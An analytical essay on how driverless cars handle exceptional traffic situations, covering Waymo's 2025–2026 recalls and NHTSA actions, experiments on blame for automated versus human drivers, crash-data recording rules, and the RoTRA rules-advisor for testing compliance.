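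When a driverless car mishandles a situation where the ordinary rules no longer apply, it may have misread the scene or lacked a suitable rule. It may also have read the scene correctly and had a suitable rule, but chosen a forbidden manoeuvre because its software gave something else priority. Each fault needs a different repair, and a company that set the wrong priorities bears more responsibility than one whose cameras missed a sign. The best-documented incidents involve Waymo, so we can't tell from them whether its competitors' cars do better.

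### The regulator's letter of July 2026

In a letter of 8 July, NHTSA (2026) told the developers of driverless systems that it had found a "clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency rejected the excuse that these were "edge cases", the industry's term for situations too rare to plan for.

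NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency". In safety engineering, this means that a system's design isn't good enough for the situation, even though nothing has broken down. The term covers incomplete specifications and poorly performing sensors or programs. NHTSA applied it to the inability "to detect and appropriately respond" to emergency scenes, which combines detecting the scene with choosing a response. That is enough for a regulator that wants the problem fixed, but it doesn't identify which part failed.

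In the letter, NHTSA told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately, and it planned to meet them by the end of July to hear their solutions. It threatened enforcement against those that left significant safety concerns unaddressed, but set no test for them to pass and no deadline for repairs. The letter named no company and gave no figures, so it is good evidence that the problem was recurring, but not of how often. By the end of November, NHTSA had opened a new inquiry into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and Waymo had filed two more recalls.

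### The traffic break of 6 November 2026

In a traffic break, police hold back traffic on a freeway, the American equivalent of a motorway, so that someone can clear the road ahead. A patrol car may switch on its lights and weave slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes what happened when a driverless Waymo met one on Interstate 280 in San Francisco:

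1. The California Highway Patrol held northbound traffic behind its cars while debris was on the road.
2. The Waymo reached the queue near John Daly Boulevard and began looking for a way round it.
3. It edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, then hesitated.
4. Several officers moved their cars to block it, and one swerved into the gap.
5. The Waymo gave up and settled back into the queue.

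*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) adds that the car briefly drove on the shoulder before the police blocked it. A passenger's video matches the Highway Patrol's account. The police had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, so they had not warned its remote staff about the traffic break.

The car may have misread the scene, for example by treating the patrol cars as slow vehicles that it could overtake. It may have recognised them as police but lacked a rule that a weaving patrol car closes the whole road, including the shoulder. Or it may have identified that the police were holding traffic but prioritised its own progress. Its hesitation fits all three explanations, and the video doesn't show which is correct. Investigators would need to know how the software classified the patrol cars and why it chose the gap over the queue.

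In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan thinks the incident shows that driving is a social activity as well as a rule-following one. When he moved to California he had never heard of a traffic break, but the first time he saw police swerving in front of him with their lights on, he slowed down and stayed behind them. A general standard would expect that kind of judgement. But a rule to obey the police would also have been enough, provided the car recognised the swerving as an instruction.

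The main danger was to people further up the road. Hogan points out that construction workers or police may believe a road is effectively closed while a robotaxi is driving down it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had been entering freeway construction zones since the spring. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes one such event on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, where its cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". If Waymo's account is accurate, these are the clearest cases of a car misreading its surroundings. They did not involve discretion, and a strictly obedient car that missed the same signs would have made the same mistake.

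On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to Waymo, the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", did not recognise the construction zone, or both. If the software did not recognise the zone, it misread the scene. If it did, and entered because it ranked some other hazard as worse, it selected a forbidden manoeuvre. The report doesn't name the other hazards, which matters because swerving between cones might be defensible to avoid a crash but not to avoid a slow lorry.

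Waymo took its cars off the freeways, updated the software and began to bring them back on 25 June. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones and give them more priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, which is sensible because it doesn't require a definite identification.

Incidents continued after the update. Rivers reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Three cars had entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, the day before the traffic break. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, notes that the three entries on 9 November came just after another software update, which Waymo had made on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Wilkins also quotes an official description of the fault as "improperly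 recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both misreading a closure and responding wrongly to it.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide after California barred its cars from the state's freeways. It then filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a permanent remedy. In the meantime, Waymo has narrowed the operational design domain so that the cars do not have to recognise freeway closures.

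### An officer the car could no longer see

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, 19 November, over how its cars behave at junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

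The car had recognised the exception and acted on it, but it seems to have misjudged how long the instruction lasted. When an officer tells a human driver to stop, the driver does not treat the instruction as cancelled because a bus passes between them. The car may have lost track of the officer, which would be a fault in how it tracks people, or it may have kept track of the officer but had no rule that a signal stays in force while the officer is out of sight. The public description is too short to tell which.

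This case also shows why recognising an exception once isn't enough. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person directing traffic isn't a police officer, or if the detour leads to a freeway the car isn't allowed to use. In the freeway example, the car could recognise the officer and understand the gesture but still have no permitted way to comply.

### School buses

The fullest public explanation of a failure is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), where Waymo describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, then drove on too soon. The software had a feature to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software could treat a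 car that was correctly waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive it past the bus to clear the way.

The car recognised the bus and had a suitable rule for staying stopped, but it misjudged the effect of waiting and let an exception for making way override that rule. The exception resembles the one that would help the ambulance at the red light, since both let a car make way for a higher-priority vehicle when it should otherwise wait. Anyone who writes such an exception has to consider what the car will do when it wrongly determines that it is in the way.

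Waymo responded by changing its software so that avoiding obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. It finished the update on 17 November 2025, and told NHTSA that the behaviour had led to 12 citations but no collisions. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's school district still wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

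Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. The Austin district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing.

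The later incidents do not prove that the original fault remained. The one on 12 January followed a remote assistant's wrong answer. The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing, notes that the agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying it has had no school bus citations since March. That would be encouraging if it reflects better driving, but a citation requires someone to see the violation and report it.

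Detecting a hazard doesn't guarantee the right response, even when no other road user is involved. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but not stop. Better cameras would not fix this problem, because the cars could already detect the flooding.

### What the crash figures can show

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents might suggest. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, put the reduction in police-reportable crashes at 68%. The two figures do not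 conflict, because police-reportable crashes include many in which nobody is hurt.

Neither comparison is a randomised experiment, so the results depend on how well the human drivers match Waymo's cars for roads, times and traffic. Waymo also carried out its own analysis, which ended before the autumn's freeway incidents. Even so, a reduction of this size over so many miles is strong evidence that the cars have fewer crashes in ordinary driving.

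Crash counts are poor evidence of judgement in exceptional situations because they leave out failures that don't cause a collision. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the autumn's closed-lane incidents. Crash counts also leave out a delayed ambulance, even if the patient dies.

Exceptional situations are also too rare to affect the average much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets police controlling traffic once every 100,000 miles. Over 270 million miles, the fleet would meet them 2,700 times. If it responded wrongly every time and one error in 500 led to an injury crash, that would add about five crashes, so a fleet with no judgement in these situations could keep almost the same safety record.

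A few alarming videos do not show that a car is unsafe overall. The 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November would be more informative if Waymo had published how many closures its cars handled correctly, and if anyone knew how often human drivers enter closed lanes. People make these mistakes too, including the other drivers who passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January. Keeping Waymo's cars off every road could cause more injuries than it prevented, if people then made the same trips in cars that crash more often. Restricting the cars only where they fail, as on the freeways, avoids most of that harm.

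A few failures are more worrying in a fleet because the cars share software and may repeat the same mistake. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in one day, and a crew working behind cones may cope with one lost driver but not with a series of them.

### What each position predicts

Strict obedience would have prevented the school bus failures that came from the priority-vehicle feature, because the car would have stayed where it was. It would also have kept the Waymo off the shoulder during the traffic break. It would probably lead to fewer illegal passes but leave more cars waiting in awkward places, and NHTSA's letter shows that blocking an ambulance can be as serious as passing a bus. It would not help when the car misses a closure sign or a remote assistant misreads the scene.

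Supporters of written exceptions would expect failures wherever the list has a gap or ranks two rules wrongly. The school bus recall fits this well, since Waymo described the conflict and changed the ranking. Supporters should also expect a corrected ranking to stop the behaviour. The later incidents would count against their position if NHTSA finds that they had the same cause, but not if it finds other causes.

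A car using a public formula would make mistakes when its weights or estimates were wrong. Waymo described much the same fault with the phrase "inappropriately prioritizing" other freeway hazards, although it hasn't said that its cars use such a formula. The traffic break would be difficult because the lane beyond the patrol cars looks empty and passing them seems unlikely to cause a collision. To handle it, the formula would have to count the danger to people the car can't see, or put a heavy penalty on passing police who are holding traffic.

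Human-like judgement is most promising in unfamiliar situations, since Hogan handled his first traffic break correctly without knowing what it was. The record so far doesn't show that driverless cars can do the same reliably. It doesn't rule out human-like judgement in software either, because the public doesn't know how much of Waymo's behaviour in these incidents came from explicit priorities and how much came from training.

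### A test that could separate them

The road record isn't enough to decide between these positions, because the incidents differ in too many ways at once. A better test would put cars through groups of similar scenes, in simulation or on a closed track, and change one feature at a time. It would also include scenes that only look exceptional, because a car that obeyed everyone who waved would pass a test made up entirely of real exceptions.

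| Scene | Right response | How the positions should differ |
|---|---|---|
| An officer waves the car through a red light | Go when the way is clear | A strictly obedient car waits for a person's approval. The others can go at once. |
| An officer signals stop, then a lorry hides the officer for five seconds | Keep waiting | A written exception works only if it states how long the signal lasts. Human-like judgement should cope without that detail. |
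| A road worker beside a red light waves to a friend | Wait | A strictly obedient car is safest. Cars with discretion may mistake the wave for an instruction. |
| Bystanders with torches warn of a fallen cable beyond a bend | Stop | A list may not cover this. A formula works only if it treats the warning as a sign of danger. Human-like judgement should stop the car. |

When a car failed, testers could repeat the scene and give the planner a correct description of it, such as "police officer, signalling stop". If the car then behaved properly, it had misread the scene the first time. If it still failed, they could check whether it had a rule for that situation. If the car had both the correct description and the rule but still moved, its priorities would be wrong. This test is harder to run on a single trained network that turns camera images directly into a path, because there may be nowhere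 to insert the description. Testers would have to alter the scene itself, for example by removing the lorry, and see whether the behaviour changed.

Testers would also need many runs. If a car handles 300 independent, representative scenes without an error, they can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such scenes. With only 30 perfect runs, they could be equally confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Careful human drivers should face the same scenes, since nobody knows how many would stop for strangers with torches.

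Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that, before lifting the ban, the state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Testing detection and response separately would make that proof more informative.

### The federal standards now being drafted

The United States has no federal performance standards for automated driving. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces A2SCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium that will gather data and speed up work on the first such standards. NHTSA runs it with an industry body linked to SAE International. The agency wants the work to inform a single national standard that would replace what it calls a patchwork of regulation.

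NHTSA is updating its technical guidance for developers for the first time since 2017 and has invited public comment. The guidance will cover interactions with emergency responders and remote assistance, both central to the incidents above. It could help developers sooner than a standard could, but it will not bind them. Deployment is continuing in the meantime, and the same announcement allows Zoox to put up to 2,500 robotaxis a year into commercial service for two years under a temporary exemption.

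American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, which in practice means that a test should give the same result whoever runs it. NHTSA could write such a test for the scene with the hidden officer. The standard would specify where the officer stands, which gesture they make and how long the lorry blocks the view, and any car that moved before the officer signalled it to go would fail. Unfamiliar situations are harder to test objectively, because NHTSA would have to keep some of the scenes secret and still show that they are all equally difficult.

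## Whom do people blame when a car uses discretion?

Even a car that passes every test will sometimes make a reasonable choice and still hit someone. If people blame cars for such choices more than they blame human drivers, a government may find it hard to let cars make them. Zhang and colleagues compared how much people blame each in three online experiments with UK residents.

### Three experiments

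Each participant read nine short illustrated stories about vehicles on British roads. In Experiment 1 (129 people), the vehicle crossed a broken white line, which is a legal discretionary action. In Experiment 2 (152 people), it crossed solid double white lines near a no-overtaking sign. In Experiment 3 (171 people), the lines were also solid, but the vehicle stayed in its lane and braked or waited.

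About half the participants read about a vehicle driven by an automated system with an impeccable safety record, and the others read about one driven by a professional driver with an equally good record. In one story, a pedestrian steps out and the vehicle crosses the line to avoid them, just as a car backs out of a driveway on the other side. Some participants read only stories that ended in a collision with minor injuries, and others read only near misses. Experiment 3 also had milder endings, such as a traffic jam. Every story included what would have happened if the vehicle had made the other choice.

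After each story, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they blamed the driver or automated system and how much they would trust it to operate safely in future. They also rated how much they blamed other people in the story, such as the pedestrian.

| | Broken line crossed | Solid double line crossed | Vehicle stayed in lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame after a bad ending | 3.92 | 5.49 | 3.54 |
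| Blame after a good ending or near miss | 2.15 | 2.90 | 1.52 |
| Blame, automated compared with human | Higher for automated, but only in emergencies | 4.54 compared with 3.86 | Higher for automated |
| Trust, automated compared with human | 5.17 compared with 7.29 | 3.94 compared with 6.17 | 5.60 compared with 7.40 |

Participants blamed the automated system more than the human for the same illegal crossing, whether or not the situation was urgent. The gap was small, with an effect size (η²) of 0.03, meaning that whether the driver was a human or an automated system accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in ratings.

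For legal crossings, the gap in blame depended on how acute the situation was. Participants blamed the automated system more than the human in emergencies, such as when a deer ran out or a trailer broke loose. They blamed the two about equally when there was more time, as with a slow cyclist, a stopped tow truck or an ambulance stuck in a jam. This interaction was also small (η² = 0.04). Zhang and colleagues grouped the stories by the patterns of blame they drew in Experiment 1, so another study should repeat the comparison with groups chosen beforehand.

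Blame depended much more on whether there was a collision than on whether the driver was a human or an automated system. In Experiment 2, average blame was 2.59 points higher after a collision than after a near miss (η² = 0.34), almost four times the difference between automated and human drivers. Psychologists call this outcome bias, because the vehicle had made the same choice in both versions and events outside its control determined the outcome.

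Participants also blamed the other people involved. When the crossing was legal, they blamed the vehicle less than the person whose action led directly to the collision or near miss, such as the driver backing out. When an illegal crossing ended in a collision, they blamed the automated system about as much as the other people, or more. Zhang and colleagues did not ask about the manufacturer, so it isn't clear whether people who blamed "the autonomous system" meant the software or the company behind it.

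In Experiment 3, participants blamed the automated vehicle more than the human driver for staying in the lane (η² = 0.04), although Zhang and colleagues had expected the opposite. The published averages for the two kinds of driver don't fit the averages for good and bad outcomes, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Blame was lower overall than in Experiment 2. This could mean that people prefer cars not to act, but it could also be because a traffic jam deserves less blame than a collision.

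### The counterfactual explanation

Zhang and colleagues based their predictions on research into counterfactual thinking, in which people compare what happened with what might have happened. When something unusual comes before an accident, people can easily think "if only the driver hadn't done that", and such thoughts tend to increase blame. Because people think of machines as following rules, a machine that breaks one should seem more unusual than a person who does the same, and so attract more blame.

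This fits the results for illegal crossings, but it doesn't explain why the gap disappeared in the calmer legal ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a manoeuvre is legal, people think more about how well the vehicle performed it and less about whether it should have tried. In their account, people expect a computer to react faster and more precisely than a person but to be worse at reading a situation, so they blame it more when it fails in an emergency and are more forgiving when the situation calls for judgement. People should then blame the human more in calm situations, but the difference there was not significant.

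Experiment 3 is harder to reconcile with the theory. People who expect machines to follow rules should excuse a car that stays behind a solid line, yet participants blamed it more than a human who did the same. A simpler explanation is that people hold automated systems to a higher standard whatever those systems do. The experiments can't show which explanation is right because they did not measure counterfactual thoughts directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future studies ask participants to write down the thoughts that come to mind.

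### Trust and willingness to use the cars

The gap in trust, with effect sizes between 0.21 and 0.24, was much larger than the gap in blame. It probably has little to do with discretion, because it was about two points whether the car crossed a broken line, crossed a solid line or stayed in its lane. Participants' prior opinions of automated vehicles were also related to how much they trusted the car in the stories, but not to how much they blamed it. Blame is therefore the better guide to what they thought of a particular manoeuvre.

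Participants who read about automated vehicles also rated their general trust in the technology, and how likely they were to use it, before and after the stories. After the legal crossings, average trust rose from 3.80 to 4.69, but the increase was significant only among those who had read about near misses. After the illegal crossings, trust did not change significantly, but the average likelihood of using an automated vehicle fell from 3.76 to 3.24 because of a drop among those who had read about collisions. In Experiment 3, both ratings rose after good endings, and the likelihood of use fell after bad ones.

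About half an hour of openly fictional stories was enough to change these ratings. British opinion may be easy to move because it is still forming. Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026), a poll for the launch of the Institute for Driverless Transport, found that many people had no view on some of the wider questions. A slim majority could name at least one benefit, but the most common single answer was that driverless cars offer none.

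Zhang and colleagues warn that people may judge every automated vehicle by the mistakes of one. They compare this to the tendency to see all members of an unfamiliar group as alike. But the inference is often reasonable for cars, because the cars in a fleet share software.

### What the British public expects

People in Britain generally expect automated cars to keep to the rules, but they also worry that such cars would get stuck. *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?* (Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst, 2021) reports on eight focus groups, which used pictures from the Highway Code to prompt discussion among 65 people who lived or worked around Bristol. It also reports on online debates with 104 participants.

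Focus group participants expected automated cars to respect speed limits and follow the Highway Code. Cyclists looked forward to cars that would leave a proper gap when overtaking and never lose patience. But participants also realised that traffic depends on people bending the rules. One described pedestrians at a crossing using eye contact to let a driver go first, and wondered how a driverless car could take part in this "consensual breaking of the rules". Another thought a car programmed for safety might wait two days to edge out of a busy junction. Others replied that engineers could program a tolerance for risk, or that the car could learn from experience.

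Ricci and colleagues argue that developers and the Law Commissions concentrate on rare exceptions, while the public wants to know how cars will handle everyday encounters. Their participants were mostly middle-aged and white, and were better educated than the general population. Those in the online debates tended to be men over 60. The focus groups met soon after two widely reported fatal crashes in March 2018, which may have made safety seem more pressing.

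Reed and colleagues asked survey respondents what a self-driving bus should do, and found support for it crossing double white lines to avoid a pedestrian. In Experiment 2, participants judged a vehicle after learning how its choice had turned out, and automated vehicles received extra blame. These findings seem to conflict, but people can support a policy and still blame a car that follows it when the outcome is bad. Zhang and colleagues propose testing this by asking people to judge a decision both before and after they learn the outcome.

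Survey respondents strongly agreed (8.94 out of 10 on average) that operators must share crash data with government investigators to help establish what happened and who was to blame. In the workshops that followed, one participant worried about not knowing whom to blame for the bus's decisions. Another said that a moped rider who was illegally following too closely was "fair game" for an accident. This participant thought breaking a rule weakened a person's claim to protection, which is a harsher standard than the legal one.

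People outside Britain may also expect automated vehicles to follow rules, even off the road. Golchoubian and Azad (2025), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, surveyed 116 people online about a self-driving golf cart moving among pedestrians. Respondents expected the cart to follow common traffic rules around groups of people, even in places without lanes or signals.

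### Complaints from San Francisco

People who share their streets with driverless cars have complained about both rule-breaking and excessive caution. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) analysed 325 comments that residents sent to the California Public Utilities Commission between February 2020 and August 2023. The commission was considering whether to permit robotaxis to charge fares in San Francisco, so the comments were not formal reports of traffic offences.

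Nordhoff read the comments to identify themes, then used a program to count the sentences that contained at least two keywords for each theme. The program counted no sentences about illegal driving, although Nordhoff quotes several. One resident reported seeing a car from the robotaxi company Cruise run a stop sign, and another reported seeing a driverless car go round a fire engine and park at a bus stop. The count is therefore a poor measure of how often residents raised the subject. The comments also cannot show how often the cars broke the law, because residents chose whether to write and nobody checked their accounts.

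They are more useful for showing what made people angry. Some residents objected that police could not cite the cars for traffic violations, and one called robotaxis "effectively above the law". Part of the complaint was that nobody would answer for an offence, regardless of how well the cars drove. Others praised the cars for obeying signs and never speeding. One cyclist felt safer around them because they treated "every stop sign like a real stop sign".

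Cars that stopped when they should have moved also frustrated residents. One resident watched a driverless car block a junction for 10 minutes behind a fire engine, and another waited 20 minutes on a bus that could not get past a driverless car. This resembles the result of Experiment 3, in which people also assigned blame for not acting.

### From blame to policy

The experiments are a better guide to how people compare humans with machines than to how they would react to a real crash. Participants lived in one country, read simplified stories and answered a single question about blame. The human driver in the stories was a professional with an impeccable record, so participants might have blamed an ordinary driver more. Some crossings that the stories presented as illegal, such as those made to avoid an accident, can be lawful in Britain. Zhang and colleagues also compared legal with illegal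 crossings across separate experiments, whose participants differed in sex and driving experience.

Blaming a car also differs from wanting to punish someone. A person might blame the software and want only a repair, or blame it very little and still think the company should compensate the victim. Zhang and colleagues did not ask about fines, compensation or bans, so a legislature cannot infer from their ratings how severe a penalty should be.

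The main warning for supporters of strict obedience is that obeying the rules does not protect a car from blame. Asking a person to approve each exception might move some of the blame to that person. In a 2020 study cited by Zhang and colleagues, Awad and colleagues found that people blame drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes. But a remote assistant is not a driver, and the cars in these stories had no human helper.

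Written exceptions could reduce blame by making a useful manoeuvre legal. After a collision, average blame was 3.92 for the legal crossing and 5.49 for the illegal one. But Zhang and colleagues leave open whether people would react the same way if the law let only automated cars cross the line. They recommend stricter conditions for manoeuvres that remain illegal for humans, so that a car performs them only when doing so is absolutely necessary and extremely safe.

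Outcome bias is a particular problem for a publicly set formula. After a fatal collision, a minister would be under pressure to change the weights even if the car had made the best choice given the information it had. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting formal criteria for judging decisions and explaining them to the public. A minister could then defend a sound decision that ended badly, and would also have to admit that a reckless decision was wrong even if nobody was hurt.

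Under a general standard of careful driving, judges and juries would usually know how the manoeuvre ended, as they already do when judging human drivers. In the experiments, a bad ending raised blame by similar amounts for human drivers and automated cars. The greater risk is that jurors would expect more of a machine than the standard requires. The gap in Experiment 2 was only 0.68 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it could matter in a close case. A judge could remind jurors to ask what a careful human driver would have done, although the experiments did not test whether this would work.

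## Can abuse be detected from the records?

To judge a car's choice fairly, a court must know what the car detected and why it moved. After an ordinary crash, investigators can question the driver and any witnesses. In *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a focus group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, considered a crash with no driver or witnesses. An unoccupied self-driving car hits a young girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone. The group called this the Molly problem and asked what information the car should have recorded.

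### What people expect the car to remember

The group helped put the question to the public. AI for Good's *Self-driving cars*, an article from ITU's own AI programme, reports that 300 people had answered by the time of a 2020 conference panel. In the results presented by the group's chair, Balcombe (2022), 99% expected the software to recall the time and place of the collision, and 98% the car's speed. Between 90% and 96% expected it to recall whether and when it detected Molly, and whether and when it recognised her as human. For near misses, 88% wanted the same recall, and 73% would ban software that lacked it. The survey circulated before an AI event, so its respondents may have cared more about such questions than most people do.

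Companies may not provide this recall voluntarily. In a related study that ITU summarises, people wanted automated cars to stop, call the police and record the scene after a crash, and most assumed they already would. But they were less willing to pay for the equipment, which suggests that regulators would have to require it.

The ITU group would also expect the developer to explain how the car predicted Molly's movements, how accurate the predictions were, and what other hazards it was tracking. If the car had crossed a solid line just before it hit her, investigators would also need to know which rule the software had set aside and for what purpose, but the survey had no question about either.

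### What companies have to store and report

An event data recorder stores a short burst of technical data around a crash. The UN rules for these recorders in cars and light vans, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, do not cover the location, date or time of the event, or any information about the driver. The recorder alone might therefore show how hard a car braked, but not the junction where it braked.

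Automated cars will need a second recorder. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a UN body adopted the first global regulations for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026. They require a data storage system for automated driving and continuous monitoring by the manufacturer, according to UN News (2026). The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of the main regulation on 30 July, giving them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object.

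*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, compares the new recorder to an aircraft's black box. The recorder logs when the automated system was in control, began an emergency manoeuvre, asked a person to take over, or detected a collision or a serious fault. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises UN guidance under which the recorder also stores the car's movements and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group working on the recorder agreed to require camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after. This is an improvement on the black boxes for automated cars that Balcombe described in 2020, when he complained that they showed only whether a person or the system was in control, and any request to hand over.

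The images would help Molly's family, but a car that crosses a solid line and hits nobody may not set off the trigger. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed a trigger in November 2025 based on time to collision, which is the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres from a cyclist and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Such a trigger would catch many near misses, but not a car that illegally crosses a solid line on an empty road.

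Manufacturers will also have to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The regulations rely more on companies' safety management and reporting than on tests with a pass mark, as the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* explains, so these reports will matter a great deal. GlobalAutoRegs also notes that in 2026 UN officials were still preparing guidance on who may see the stored data and what "readily accessible" means.

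American reporting also starts from crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 systems. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* describes the main test before the order's planned expiry in April 2026. Companies had to report a crash if the technology was engaged in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. In May 2026, NHTSA sought approval to reinstate the reporting with changes (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

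A fleet could cross solid lines every day to save time and never appear in these crash reports. In California, police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, but only if an officer learns of the violation.

A British proposal comes closer to what investigators of discretion need. In *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, recommended that developers be able to explain the key decisions a car made before any collision, near miss or other "notifiable event". It also expected the regulator to add new kinds of notifiable event as they came to light. The regulator could therefore make every crossing of a solid line notifiable, whether or not anyone was hurt.

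### A decision record

SAE's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles (ADS-DVs)* recommends 39 data elements to help investigators establish what an automated system "saw" and "did". These data could show, for example, that a van was stopped in the lane and the car went round it. An investigator of possible abuse would also want to know what the software treated as its justification and what else it could have done.

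A decision record would add this information for each discretionary action. In the invented example below, a car has crossed a solid line to pass a stalled van, under a written exception like those described earlier.

| Field | Example entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number, time and place | No. 48,213, 17:42:08, High Street northbound | Whether any records are missing from the sequence |
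| Software version and settings | Version 9.4; a vehicle counts as stalled after 20 seconds | Which other cars would have done the same |
| State of the trip | 6 minutes late on reaching the van | Whether late cars cross more readily |
| What the car detected | Van stationary for 24 seconds, oncoming lane clear for 130 metres, with images | Whether the car misread the scene |
| Rule set aside | Solid white line | Whether the software knew the line was solid |
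| Ground | Stationary vehicle blocking the lane | Whether the images support it |
| Alternatives | Wait, with a predicted delay of 3 minutes | Whether crossing was necessary |
| Remote input | None | Whether a person suggested or approved the action |
| Action and result | Crossed at 10 mph, returned after 7 seconds, nobody braked | Whether the car kept to the conditions |
| Later access | Viewed by the operator at 18:10, no changes | Whether anyone altered the record |

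The software version matters because a company can update its cars overnight, and testers cannot repeat a car's choice without knowing which version it was running. The record of remote input needs to include the question, the answer, and the name of the person who answered. Without that record, an investigator of the Austin school bus case could have missed the remote assistant's wrong answer and blamed Waymo's software alone.

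The car should keep recording until it is back in its lane or has stopped for good, even if that takes longer than 7 seconds. It also needs a backup trigger, because software that misreads a solid line as a broken one will not detect that it has set aside a rule, and so will not open a record. The operator could find these cases by comparing each car's path with a map of road markings.

### Checking behaviour without the source code

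With such records, an outsider could check a car's behaviour against the law. Companies rarely want to show anyone their source code, and the code of a trained network would not explain much anyway. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, in which Joe Collenette, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher also discuss the Queensland overtaking study, offers a way round this. They built RoTRA (Rules of the Road Advisor), a separate program that contains the British rules and works as follows:

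1. The car sends RoTRA its context (standard or emergency), its beliefs, such as "the light is red", and its intentions, such as "approach the light".
2. RoTRA finds every rule for that context whose conditions all appear in the message.
3. It returns the actions those rules call for, labelled "must" if they have legal force and "should" if they are only advice.
4. The car decides what to do, and a tester compares its behaviour with the list.

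For example, a query about a car that has driven out of fog with its fog lights on returns the answer that the car must turn them off. Collenette and colleagues went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code and wrote 313 program rules, some of which cover only part of an original rule. A sample query took about a thousandth of a second.

They then gave two simple simulated drivers a small driving test, with a traffic light, a slow vehicle to overtake and a right turn across traffic. One driver followed all of RoTRA's advice and did well. The other, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" instructions and otherwise drove as fast as it could. It stopped at red lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after passing and made its right turn in front of oncoming traffic. They would have failed this driver, although it had broken no "must" rule. A company might exploit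 a loosely worded standard in a similar way.

The tester also sees how the car interpreted its surroundings. If a car runs a red light after recording the light as green, it probably misread the scene. If it recorded the light as red and went anyway, the tester has a reason to look for abuse.

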